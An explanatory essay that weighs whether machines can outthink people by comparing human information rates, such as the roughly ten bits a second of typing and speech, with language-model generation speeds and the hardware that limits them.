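# Can machines outthink people? Speed, language and general intelligence

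## The argument and the terms it uses

Philosophers have long asked whether a machine could outthink a person, and computer scientists have treated this as a practical question since the middle of the twentieth century. A machine outthinks people if it gets better results than they do on mental tasks. The case that machines could do this rests largely on two observations, that computers work far faster than brains and that they have learned language. Descartes thought no machine could use language as people do, and Alan Turing made it the medium of his 1950 test for machine intelligence.

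Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Machines run much faster than brains.
2. Machines have learned language.
3. Language was the hardest or most distinctive human ability, or else it is one learnable skill among others.
4. Therefore machines can surpass human thinking.

The argument treats speed as a multiplier. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with neurons, the fastest of which fire only about a hundred times a second. Suppose a machine needed a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike. At a billion operations a second, it would do the work of a million spikes in the time the neuron fired a hundred times, making it 10,000 times faster. The supplement offers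 the thousand as a generous allowance, not as a prediction of what a full simulation of a neuron would take. The estimate also applies only once somebody has worked out which computations to run.

According to the speed argument, if a machine can think as people do, it will surpass them because its hardware runs faster. Whether it can think that way matters more than how much faster it runs. Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, pointed out that very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody considers them intelligent. The argument therefore uses language as evidence that a machine can think as people do.

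### Two readings of step three

Suppose that nothing could use language well without being able to think well. Then a fluent machine can already think well, and speed multiplies that ability, so it nearly follows that machines can outthink people. The argument depends entirely on fluency as evidence of thought, and under this assumption the evidence is strong.

The learnable-skill argument starts from the premise that language is a skill, like playing chess or reading an X-ray. If so, a machine's fluency is little evidence of what else it can do today. But people once thought language was too subtle to learn from examples alone, and a machine learned it, so other abilities that seem out of reach may be learnable too. The conclusion is about what machines could learn to do with further training, which someone would still have to carry out.

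The view that language is the mark of thought and the view that language is a skill disagree about a machine that writes beautifully and reasons badly. If the first view is right, such a machine should not exist, or should turn out on inspection to write less well than it seemed to. If language is a skill, the machine is unremarkable, because it has learned one skill and not yet another. It is easy to slide between the two views, taking the strong evidence from one and the modest assumption from the other.

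Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, take the second view of that case. They consider it a fallacy to infer that something good at language is also good at thought. They trace the fallacy to our experience with other people, since a sensible sentence normally comes from a sensible person. The same habit led people in the 1960s to credit Eliza, a simple chatbot, with intelligence. They also reject the reverse inference, that something bad at reasoning must be bad at language. They instead distinguish formal competence, getting the form of a language right, from functional competence, using language to reason and act in the world.

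"Three boxes of six eggs make eighteen" and "Three boxes of six eggs make seventeen" are equally good English, but only the first is true. Formal competence does not help anyone choose between them, so a speaker who always picked the right number would be showing an ability beyond grammar.

The distinction weakens the inference from fluency to thought, but it doesn't show that fluent machines can't think. Mahowald and colleagues themselves note that people convey a lot of knowledge and reasoning through language, so a machine trained on text picks up abilities that aren't linguistic. The extent of those abilities is an empirical question.

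A bolder form of the learnable-skill argument hardly depends on language. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave it at the University of Toronto, which honoured him on 6 June 2025 (Kalvapalle, 2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, his premise was that "the brain is a biological computer", and he concluded that an AI could do anything a person can learn. If the premise is right, machines could in principle learn any human skill, but the premise doesn't settle how long each skill will take or whether present methods are the right ones. Sutskever guessed three, five or perhaps ten years, and he called the AI of the day "so deficient". The success with language bears on these two questions because it is evidence about methods engineers already have.

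### Results, consciousness and superintelligence

Judging by results keeps the question separate from consciousness. A chess program wins its games whether or not it is conscious, and a conscious machine might be bad at chess. The claim with practical consequences is that a machine could diagnose illness better than doctors or prove theorems better than mathematicians. That claim does not depend on whether the word "thinking" implies understanding as well as correct output, though it is fair to object that it does. Because of that objection, "thought" in the phrase "mark of thought" has to mean a broad ability to get things right. If it meant an inner life, fluency would have to be proof of one, which step 4 does not need.

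The usual word for a machine that outthinks people at almost everything is superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creativity in science. His definition explicitly leaves open whether such an intellect is conscious. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes the definition from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is even more plainly about performance: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions require breadth, so a calculator does not qualify even though it outperforms everyone at long division.

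In the book, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which literary translation can illustrate. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster, like a translator of ordinary talent who translates a long novel in a morning. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists now, such as a million ordinary translators coordinated so well that they translate a whole national library into English in a week. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, like a translator who finds an English equivalent for a pun that every human translator has given up on.

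The speed argument alone yields only the first of these. More minds also can't fully substitute for a faster one. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide written for an online reading group on the book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching together find it only a little sooner than one person. Collective intelligence works best on tasks that can be split into parts.

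Bostrom holds that any of the three forms could in time develop the technology for the other two. Wilks finds this odd. He asks why faster thinking should lead to better thinking when, on his reading of the history, AI improved through better theories and algorithms and through larger capacity. They disagree less than it seems, because Bostrom thinks speed would help indirectly, by giving a fast mind more working time to find better theories. But the speed argument then depends heavily on whether a lack of time is what limits such research.

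"Surpass human thinking" also needs a comparison group. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It sets a far higher bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI), which should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time. A machine could be better than any individual and still worse than a research field, so an argument that machines can outthink the median person may not show that they can outthink the field. The report fixes the date of the technology because people do better with better tools, and people equipped with an ASI could do whatever the ASI could.

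They also list speed as only one of several advantages of digital minds. For instance, a program, unlike a person, can be copied along with everything it has learned. So step 1 may understate the machine's advantages even where it overstates the value of speed.

### How a machine learns language

Step 2 is about neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units in layers, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, combines them and passes on a result. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and the weights determine what the network does. They come from training rather than being written by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a training procedure adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake, and in the process the network comes to represent patterns that no programmer specified.

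A language model is a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of text, called a token. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average for English at about three quarters of a word. The sentence "Three boxes of six eggs make eighteen." would probably be eight tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. Rarer words split into several tokens. In an example from *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "trumpet" is a single token but "flugelhorn" splits into four: "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn".

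The first stage of training is pretraining. The network receives "Three boxes of six eggs make" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the one to come next. Most current models use a design called the transformer, which has a mechanism, known as attention, for weighting the parts of the input that matter most, here presumably "three" and "six". Suppose the network gives "eighteen" a probability of 5 per cent. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next:

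error = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0

If the probability had been 60 per cent, the error would have been about 0.5, and at 100 per cent it would have been zero. The training procedure then works back through the network, calculates which way to shift each weight to reduce the error, and shifts it slightly. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

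The network may make only a small error on the egg sentence because its training text contained the same words, or because it learned something that works like multiplication. To find out which, a tester has to change the numbers to ones the training text is unlikely to contain.

Pretraining rewards a model for continuing text as its human writers did, mistakes included. Developers therefore train it further. One of their main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and developers adjust it according to a score for the result. For example, the model might answer the question "How many eggs are there in three boxes of six?" many times. A program checks each final number against 18, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Where no program can check the result, as with the tone of a letter, developers can use human judgements as the score.

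The method can work with surprisingly little human guidance. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reported that reinforcement learning alone could bring out reasoning ability, without examples of reasoning labelled by people. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* likened the process to a person working at a puzzle by trial and error. This complicates the argument about language, because when a model trained this way does well at mathematics, some of its success comes from practising mathematics, not only from learning language.

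Such a model often learns to write out intermediate text, called its chain of thought, before it answers. For the eggs, it might write "six and six is twelve, and six more is eighteen", then answer 18. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so once the model has written "twelve", only an easy addition remains. Harder problems can take far longer chains, so even a fast machine can keep its user waiting. According to OpenAI, users pay for these reasoning tokens but do not see them as part of the answer, and a short reply may have used many more tokens than it displays.

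Systems built in this way now do far more than converse. Genewein and colleagues note that AI has translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and has found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them. They judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI.

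## How fast people think, and why hardware speed is a poor measure

People who claim that machines run much faster than brains usually cite how often a part can switch and how fast signals travel. Bostrom gives figures for both in a passage of *Superintelligence*, which AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, reproduces as the web page *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while the clock of a 2-gigahertz microprocessor ticks 2 billion times, ten million times as often. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while processors can exchange signals by light at 300 million metres a second, 2.5 million times as fast. Signals in ordinary wiring are slower than light, but not by enough to change the comparison much.

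Signal speed also limits how large a mind can be. If any two parts must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, or 5 milliseconds each way, they can be at most 60 centimetres apart at nerve speed. At the speed of light they can be up to 1,500 kilometres apart, and Bostrom compares the resulting machine to a dwarf planet in size.

Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 10,000 times human speed already allows for a thousand transistor operations per neural spike. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes hundreds of transistors that represent the strength of one neuron's signal and change state a thousand times in sequence during a single spike. The allowance doesn't cover determining whether the neuron fires at all. Nobody agrees on how much circuitry that would take, but Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand sequential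 steps, because biology does most of its computing in parallel. Another thousand steps would halve their figure to 5,000.

### From clock ticks to thoughts

A chip's clock speed doesn't measure how fast it does useful work. The blog post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives the example of the A100, a graphics chip used for AI, which has a clock that ticks roughly a billion times a second. Reading from or writing to the chip's fastest cache, a small store of memory close to the processor, takes about 30 ticks, and the next cache takes 200 to 350. If every step of a calculation had to wait 300 ticks for its data, the chip would complete about 3 million steps a second. That is about 17,000 times a neuron's top firing rate, compared with 5 million times for the raw clock speed. The thousand-operation discount is large enough to cover a delay like this. But a thought takes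 many steps, and the number depends on the program.

The brain makes up for slow parts by using a great many of them at once. Suppose a clerk who adds a hundred times faster than anyone else has to total a column of 1,000 numbers. She needs 999 additions, one after another. A team of 500 ordinary clerks can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and have the total after ten rounds, at almost the same moment as she does. Predicting who will finish first requires knowing how the work divides up as well as how fast each clerk adds.

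In the early 1980s the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard estimated how many steps in a row the brain can take when it recognises a face or understands a word. People can do either in about half a second. If a neuron needs about 5 milliseconds to take in signals and fire, that leaves time for only 100 steps. Bostrom uses the same limit, and thinks the true number may be a few dozen. So anything the brain does in half a second takes very few steps, with huge numbers of neurons active at each.

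The brain is at a disadvantage on any task that needs a long chain of steps. If each number in a sequence depends on the one before, working in parallel doesn't help to find the thousandth, and a chip can find it before a neuron has fired once. Bostrom points out that many of the most useful algorithms are sequential in this way.

On tasks that suit the brain, a machine that copied the brain's method would also need only 100 steps. At a thousand clock ticks per step and a billion ticks a second, it would finish in a tenth of a millisecond, 5,000 times faster than the brain, if it had enough circuitry to handle every neuron at once. With a thousandth of that circuitry, it would have to process the neurons in batches and would be only five times faster. With a ten-thousandth, it would be slower than the brain. The machine's speed therefore depends on how much computing the brain does in total,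 as well as on how fast the machine's parts run.

Estimates of that total differ by a factor of a thousand. *Artificial Stupidity: Data We Need to Make Machines Our Equals* cites an estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second, scaled up from the computing a robot needs to find edges in an image. It also cites Bostrom's estimate of at most about 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, based on the number of synapses, the connections between neurons. A machine that performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would have ten times the brain's capacity on the first estimate and a hundredth of it on the second.

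Counting operations also leaves out the work of moving information around. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that instead, using traversed edges per second (TEPS), roughly the number of links in a network that a computer can follow each second. Its estimate for the brain is between 18 trillion and 640 trillion TEPS, somewhat more than the supercomputers of the time could manage, and it rests on several assumptions about how to count a neuron's signals. Even an exact figure would describe only the brain's capacity, not how long a person takes to do something.

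### Ten bits a second

The other approach is to time people at tasks. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), collects such measurements from most of a century of research and from competitive games. It expresses each as an information rate, the number of bits of task-relevant choice a person makes per second. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one thing from 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. In Twenty Questions, a player thinks of something within a few seconds, and a good guesser usually identifies it. Since the answers supply at most 20 bits, the player chose it at 10 bits a second or less.

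The general formula is:

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

Here H(A) is the entropy of the person's actions, meaning the uncertainty in bits about what they will do in the next second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything that has happened so far. If a typist copies a manuscript without mistakes, an observer who has the manuscript can predict every key, so H(A|C) is zero and all of H(A) counts. Yawning or hitting a key slightly harder doesn't count, because neither changes the text.

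A very good typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English carries about one bit per character on average. A free choice among 26 letters would carry 4.7 bits, but English letters are often predictable. Almost anyone can supply the letter that follows "Thank you very m", so that letter carries almost no information. Typists rely on this predictability, and their speed collapses when they have to type random letters. Most people type much slower than 120 words a minute. The New York Times (2024) described a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51, which would make their rate about 4 bits a second.

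The obvious suspicion is that fingers are slow and the mind behind them is quick. To test it, Zheng and Meister looked for a task that separates taking information in from acting on it, and found one in competitions where people solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. In 2023 the American speedcuber Tommy Cherry studied a scrambled cube for about 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it in a little over seven more. A cube has about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible arrangements, roughly 2<sup>65</sup>, so he had to take in 65 bits:

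65 bits ÷ 5.5 s ≈ 11.8 bits/s

His hands had little to do during those seconds, but the rate was still close to the typist's. Meister argues in The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'* that fingers and vocal cords are well matched to the rest of the system and do not hold it back.

Cherry had to hold the cube in memory, which might have slowed him down. Contestants who memorise a shuffled deck of cards have to hold it for much longer, since they start to recall the order only five minutes after first seeing it. The 2018 record holder needed 12.74 seconds to study the deck. A deck has about 2<sup>226</sup> possible orders, so the rate was nearly 18 bits a second, no lower than for the cube.

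| Activity | Bits per second, from Zheng and Meister |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Responding to one of several lights | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Studying a cube before a blindfolded solve | 11.8 |
| Listening to spoken English | about 13 |
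| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

"Ten" is a loose summary, since the highest figure is about ten times the lowest, and some figures are rougher than others. The StarCraft figure assumes that each keystroke carries as much information as a letter of English, which is probably too high because players press the same few keys repeatedly. The figure for recognising objects comes from tasks that last half a second, and nobody has shown that people can sustain that rate for longer.

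The reading figure may also be too high. Zheng and Meister assume that the eye rests on a spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine letters each time, at one bit per letter. That implies at least 336 words a minute. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites 238 words a minute for non-fiction, which comes to about 20 bits a second by the same arithmetic. By either estimate, people read English faster than they can type it, so the typist's 10 bits a second is not the fastest a mind can process text.

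The row for lights draws on the oldest research. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick had people respond to one of up to ten lamps. According to *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, their reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of choices, which implies a constant rate of information. At 5 bits a second, doubling the number of lamps adds a fifth of a second. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how unpredictable their stimuli were and how long people saw them, then used people's errors to estimate the capacity of cognitive control, the process of choosing what to attend to. They found it was only 3 to 4 bits a second.

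### The gap inside the brain

Far more information enters the nervous system than shows up in behaviour. A cone cell can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion and divide it by the ten bits a second of human behaviour. The result is a ratio of a hundred million, which they consider perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

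Some of that ratio comes from where they measure. Neighbouring cones receive much the same light, so many of their signals are redundant, and the retina removes much of that redundancy. The optic nerve has a million fibres. At 50 spikes a second per fibre and 2 bits a spike, it carries at most about 100 million bits a second. Xie and Alanwar cite a lower estimate of around 10 million, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. Measured at the nerve, the ratio is between one million and ten million, which still needs explaining.

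Individual neurons give even stronger evidence against the idea that fast parts make a fast thinker. A typical neuron in the cortex fires a few times a second and so transmits about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person. The brain has nearly 100 billion neurons, so if their capacities added up to the speed of thought, people would think billions of times faster than they do.

Zheng and Meister attribute much of the discrepancy to people doing one thing at a time. Someone at a party can follow only one conversation, though their ears take in all of them. Chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, although examining them all at once would be an enormous advantage. Meister told Scientific American that a thousand simultaneous thoughts at 10 bits a second each would shrink the discrepancy. It is unknown why people can't think this way. A shortage of neurons seems an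 unlikely reason, since a realistic simulation of a simple decision needs only about 2,000 neurons.

Zheng and Meister expect machines to excel at every task people now do, simply because computing power doubles every two years. They imagine roads rebuilt for vehicles that think at thousands of bits a second. Programs that play StarCraft against people in tournaments must keep to a rate of actions that humans can sustain, which is good evidence that machines can act faster than people. But the general prediction doesn't follow from their data. The human brain has a vast amount of hardware and an output of 10 bits a second, and they can't explain why the output is so low. A machine with more computing power might also fail to turn it into useful choices.

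Information rate is a limited measure of thinking. A poet who spends four hours on one line of forty characters produces about 0.003 bits a second, while a photocopier can reproduce the finished poem in moments. The rate measures how quickly someone can turn what they perceive or remember into correct actions, so it suits tasks like typing and memorising cards, but it doesn't count the possibilities the poet considered and rejected.

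### What the ten bits leave out

The best-known objection is that the limit does not apply to the unconscious control of the body. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and J. A. Pruszynski make this argument in a 2025 comment titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, though they accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought. Xie and Alanwar summarize them as saying that unconscious control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's information throughput. Sauerbrei had already told The New York Times that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he called the case for a low rate in conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

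Meister agrees that the tasks were mostly conscious ones. He told Neith, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, that faster unconscious processing is possible in principle but that he has seen no evidence of it. He and Zheng cite kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself to match what they saw. The stripes narrowed the range of orientations the kittens saw from 180 degrees to about 40, so a brain that adapted perfectly would have absorbed log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a decent reply to the claim that people unconsciously absorb large amounts of data, but it doesn't address Sauerbrei's point about controlling a moving body from one moment to the next.

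Much of this disagreement is about what to count. When someone trips on a kerb and recovers, muscles in the legs, trunk and arms make rapid corrections. Counting only the outcome, staying upright, gives about one bit, while counting the signals needed to produce it gives far more. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, makes the same distinction for someone solving a Rubik's cube. The figure of 10 bits a second covers only the solver's choices about which face to turn, a few each second, and leaves out the practised movements, reflexes, touch and cube mechanics that do the rest.

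That seems the right way to read the number. It is a fair figure to use when comparing people with a machine that writes, reads or picks chess moves. Comparing people with a robot that has to cross a muddy field would require a different human figure, probably a much higher one, and no good estimate exists for the whole body.

People may think faster than they can express their thoughts. Elon Musk has said that fingers are too slow a link between mind and machine, and that his brain-implant company, Neuralink, exists to provide a faster one. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would do as well. The cube and card tasks support their prediction, since neither depends much on fast hands. But Jiang notes that every existing estimate comes from behaviour produced through an ordinary body. A faster internal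 stream of plans or meanings could exist without showing up in any of these estimates, and how fast it might run is an open question.

### Why speech has two different rates

Speech is the human ability closest to what language models do, and published estimates of how fast it conveys information differ by a factor of three. One estimate, 39 bits a second, comes from recordings in 17 languages. People speak some languages at more syllables per second, but each syllable carries less information, so the information rates are about the same.

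Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, put the information rate of English conversation at 13.2 bits a second. They used a language model to estimate the probability of each word given the previous 128 tokens, then converted that probability into bits with the formula for a language model's training error, using base-2 logarithms. A word with a probability of one in sixteen carries 4 bits, which is close to the average they found. To get the rate, they divided the bits by the time the speakers took, over nearly 55,000 uninterrupted stretches of twelve words each.

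Zheng and Meister attribute the gap between 13 and 39 bits per second to context. "Protein" is a fairly rare word and carries a lot of information on its own. It carries much less in a sentence about why people should eat more fish, because the listener half expects it. The 39-bit estimate takes little account of this predictability, and Zheng and Meister point out that the paper reporting it acknowledged the true rate must be lower. The 13-bit estimate is therefore better for a listener who is following the conversation.

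The figure is still an estimate that depends on how well the language model predicts the next word. A friend across the table can see gestures and may guess the word more often than the model does, in which case the true rate is below 13. A listener who has stopped paying attention will be surprised more often. Neither figure includes what a voice conveys beyond the words, such as the speaker's mood or identity.

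The figure of 13 bits a second also agrees with the table's figure for listening, which Zheng and Meister calculated differently, by multiplying the 160 words a minute recommended for narrators by their usual five characters a word and one bit a character. People in conversation talk faster, at about 3.3 words a second, but each word carries slightly less information. Engineers measure a language model's speed in tokens a second. If a token is three quarters of a word, ordinary talk runs at a little over four tokens a second and expert typing at fewer than three.

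## How fast a language model thinks

A language model runs its whole network once for each token it writes. A program feeds the text so far through the layers, picks one of the tokens the network rates as more likely, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 runs. These have to happen one after another, because the network can't calculate what follows "Three boxes of six eggs make eighteen" until the program has added "eighteen".

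A language model reads much faster than it writes. All the tokens of a question exist from the start, so a chip can process them together, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) explains that once the model begins to write, those units sit mostly idle, waiting for weights to arrive from memory. A large model has too many weights to keep right beside the arithmetic units, so a graphics chip (GPU) has to fetch them again for each token. Faster arithmetic units would therefore hardly speed up the writing.

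### How memory sets the speed

The time spent fetching weights gives a rule of thumb for the fastest speed at which one user can receive text:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second. Take a model with 70 billion weights, which engineers also call parameters, and store each one in 2 bytes. The weights come to 140 gigabytes. If a chip can read 3.35 terabytes a second, the limit is:

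3,350 GB/s ÷ 140 GB ≈ 24 tokens/s

That is 18 words a second, nearly seven times the pace of a narrator. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), even the best memory of this type allows only a few tens of tokens a second for such a model. By the same arithmetic, a phone whose memory delivers 77 gigabytes a second can produce at most about 19 tokens a second with a model of 8 billion parameters compressed to 4 gigabytes. Current phones come close to that limit.

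The rule leaves out the context. A model also has to read back the intermediate results it stored for every earlier token, so real speeds fall below the limit, especially in long conversations.

Data centres serve many users each time a chip reads through a model's weights, much as the translator could write one word for each of fifty customers on one read-through of her dictionary. In an example from *Human-Less LLM Serving*, an A100 chip can read all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model about 145 times a second, so no single user can get more than about 145 tokens a second. Its arithmetic units could handle something like 10,000 tokens a second. Serving many users at once uses the spare capacity, so the chip's total output is far higher than the speed any one user sees.

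A system's total output and the speed of a single session can differ by a factor of a thousand. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a set of benchmark results, lists a rack of 72 GPUs that produced more than a million tokens a second in total with the open model gpt-oss 120B. On the same type of rack, a single session of another model got 848 tokens a second, according to EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. Bostrom would count the total output as a collective advantage, like having a large crowd of thinkers, so only the single-session speed is relevant to the speed argument.

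Ordinary chat services are slower still. They commonly aim for 10 to 20 tokens a second, or one every 50 to 100 milliseconds, partly because people read only about five a second and don't need faster output.

### Ways around the limit

The easiest way to speed up a model is to store each weight in fewer bits, though this makes each weight less exact. At 4 bits instead of 16, the 70-billion-parameter model shrinks to 35 gigabytes and its maximum speed rises from 24 to 96 tokens a second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that two generations of new chips raised bandwidth by about the same factor.

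Engineers can also split the model across several chips, which read their shares of the weights in parallel. Eight chips would raise the limit from 96 to about 770 tokens a second, but the chips have to exchange results before the next layer can start. Suppose the model has 80 layers, with two exchanges per layer that take 5 microseconds each. The exchanges add 0.8 milliseconds to every token, reducing the speed to about 475 tokens a second. Even with infinitely fast memory, the model could not exceed 1,250. *LIMINAL* (2025) found the same pattern in simulations of much larger systems: two to four times today's usual bandwidth would help a great deal, but beyond that the delays between chips become the main limit.

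The survey *LLM Inference Unveiled* (2024) describes another approach, which is to use fewer of the model's weights for each token. Sparse models, usually called mixtures of experts, choose a few blocks of weights for each token and skip the rest. Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B has 480 billion parameters but uses only 35 billion at a time, so its maximum speed is that of a much smaller model. The reduction in weights used is greatest when the model serves a single user, because different users' tokens use different blocks.

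The survey's other approach is to get more tokens from each pass. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, perhaps "eighteen", "eggs" and "altogether". The large model can check all three in one pass because, like the tokens in a user's question, they are already available. It keeps the predicted tokens that come before the first one it rejects. With an average of three tokens per pass, a speed of 475 tokens a second would rise to about 1,400, before accounting for the time the small model takes. Predictable text speeds up the most because the small model can predict it correctly.

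The phone maker Xiaomi combined several of these methods in June 2026. Dr. Web's *1000 Tokens/s* describes how its trillion-parameter model MiMo-V2.5-Pro reached 1,000 tokens a second on one ordinary machine with eight GPUs, and up to about 1,200 in a demonstration. Xiaomi used 4-bit numbers for much of the model, had it predict several tokens per pass, and ran it on software that removed the tiny pauses between operations.

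Diffusion language models go further and don't have to generate text from left to right. In an explanation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the program starts with a text made up entirely of blank tokens. The network predicts them all at once, and the program keeps a tenth of the predictions and runs the network again with those filled in. After ten runs the text is complete, whatever its length. Willison recorded Google's Gemini Diffusion at 857 tokens a second in May 2025. In June 2026 its open successor, DiffusionGemma, generated 2,409 tokens for him in 4.4 seconds. The method's weakness is that tokens chosen in the same run can't depend on each other. Google compared Gemini Diffusion's quality to that of one of its cheapest models.

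Hardware makers can also reduce the memory bottleneck by storing the weights next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Cerebras builds processors from whole wafers, the discs of silicon that other companies cut into many chips, and each wafer holds 44 gigabytes of very fast memory. A press release by Cerebras (2026) gives the bandwidth of its newest wafer as 43.2 petabytes a second, almost 13,000 times the figure in the example above. By the rule of thumb, a 35-gigabyte model could then produce more than a million tokens a second. The company's measured figure, on GPT-OSS-120B, is just over 4,400. At that point memory is no longer the main obstacle. The layers still have to run in order, and most of the wafer is idle for any one user while a single layer runs.

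Space on the wafer is also limited. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) notes that logic and memory already fill the whole surface, so adding more of one leaves less room for the other, while models and contexts keep growing. Cerebras plans to stack memory on top of the wafer two generations from now.

The most radical design builds the weights permanently into the chip. A Toronto company, Taalas, has done this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and reached 17,000 tokens a second for one user. Cerebras reaches about 1,900 with the same model, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. Apart from small adjustments, the Taalas chip can run only that one model, so switching to a better one means buying a new chip. The chip maker AMD announced in August 2026 that it was buying Taalas, so it evidently thinks there is a market, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire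 AI models into silicon* (2026).

### How fast the leading models run

For a long time, users who wanted a faster model had to accept a weaker one. That changed in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* announced a service that ran GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most intelligent model, at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. The service ran on Cerebras hardware and was open only to selected customers.

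OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, got an Ultrafast mode of its own at the end of September. It is slower, at up to 300 tokens a second, and costs six times the standard price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's developer conference. But it runs on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs and went on general sale, according to Harris's *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (2026), which puts the gain at up to eight times standard speed. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured the standard version at 54 tokens a second, so 300 would be less than six times as fast. The high price makes sense if each chip has to serve fewer people at once to maintain that speed.

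| Model and hardware | Tokens per second for one user | Time to write 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 54 | 9 min 16 s |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, NVIDIA | 300 | 1 min 40 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, Cerebras | 750 | 40 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, NVIDIA rack | 848 | 35 s |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, eight GPUs | 1,000 | 30 s |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Cerebras CS-4 | 4,400 | 7 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Taalas | 17,000 | 2 s |

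The two fastest entries are weaker models than OpenAI's flagships, so the table mostly shows a tradeoff between ability and speed. That tradeoff may be shrinking. SnipVote's *Cerebras Deploys Trillion-Parameter AI Models* (2026), which contains AI-written summaries of a Cerebras post, reports 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second for Kimi K3, a model with 3 trillion parameters spread over 59 wafers.

### From tokens to thoughts

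GPT-5.6 Sol writes 750 tokens a second, or about 560 words at three quarters of a word per token. A narrator reads aloud at 2.7 words a second, so the model writes about 200 times faster than a person talks. If a word has five characters and each character carries one bit of information, the model produces about 2,800 bits a second, compared with 10 for a very good typist.

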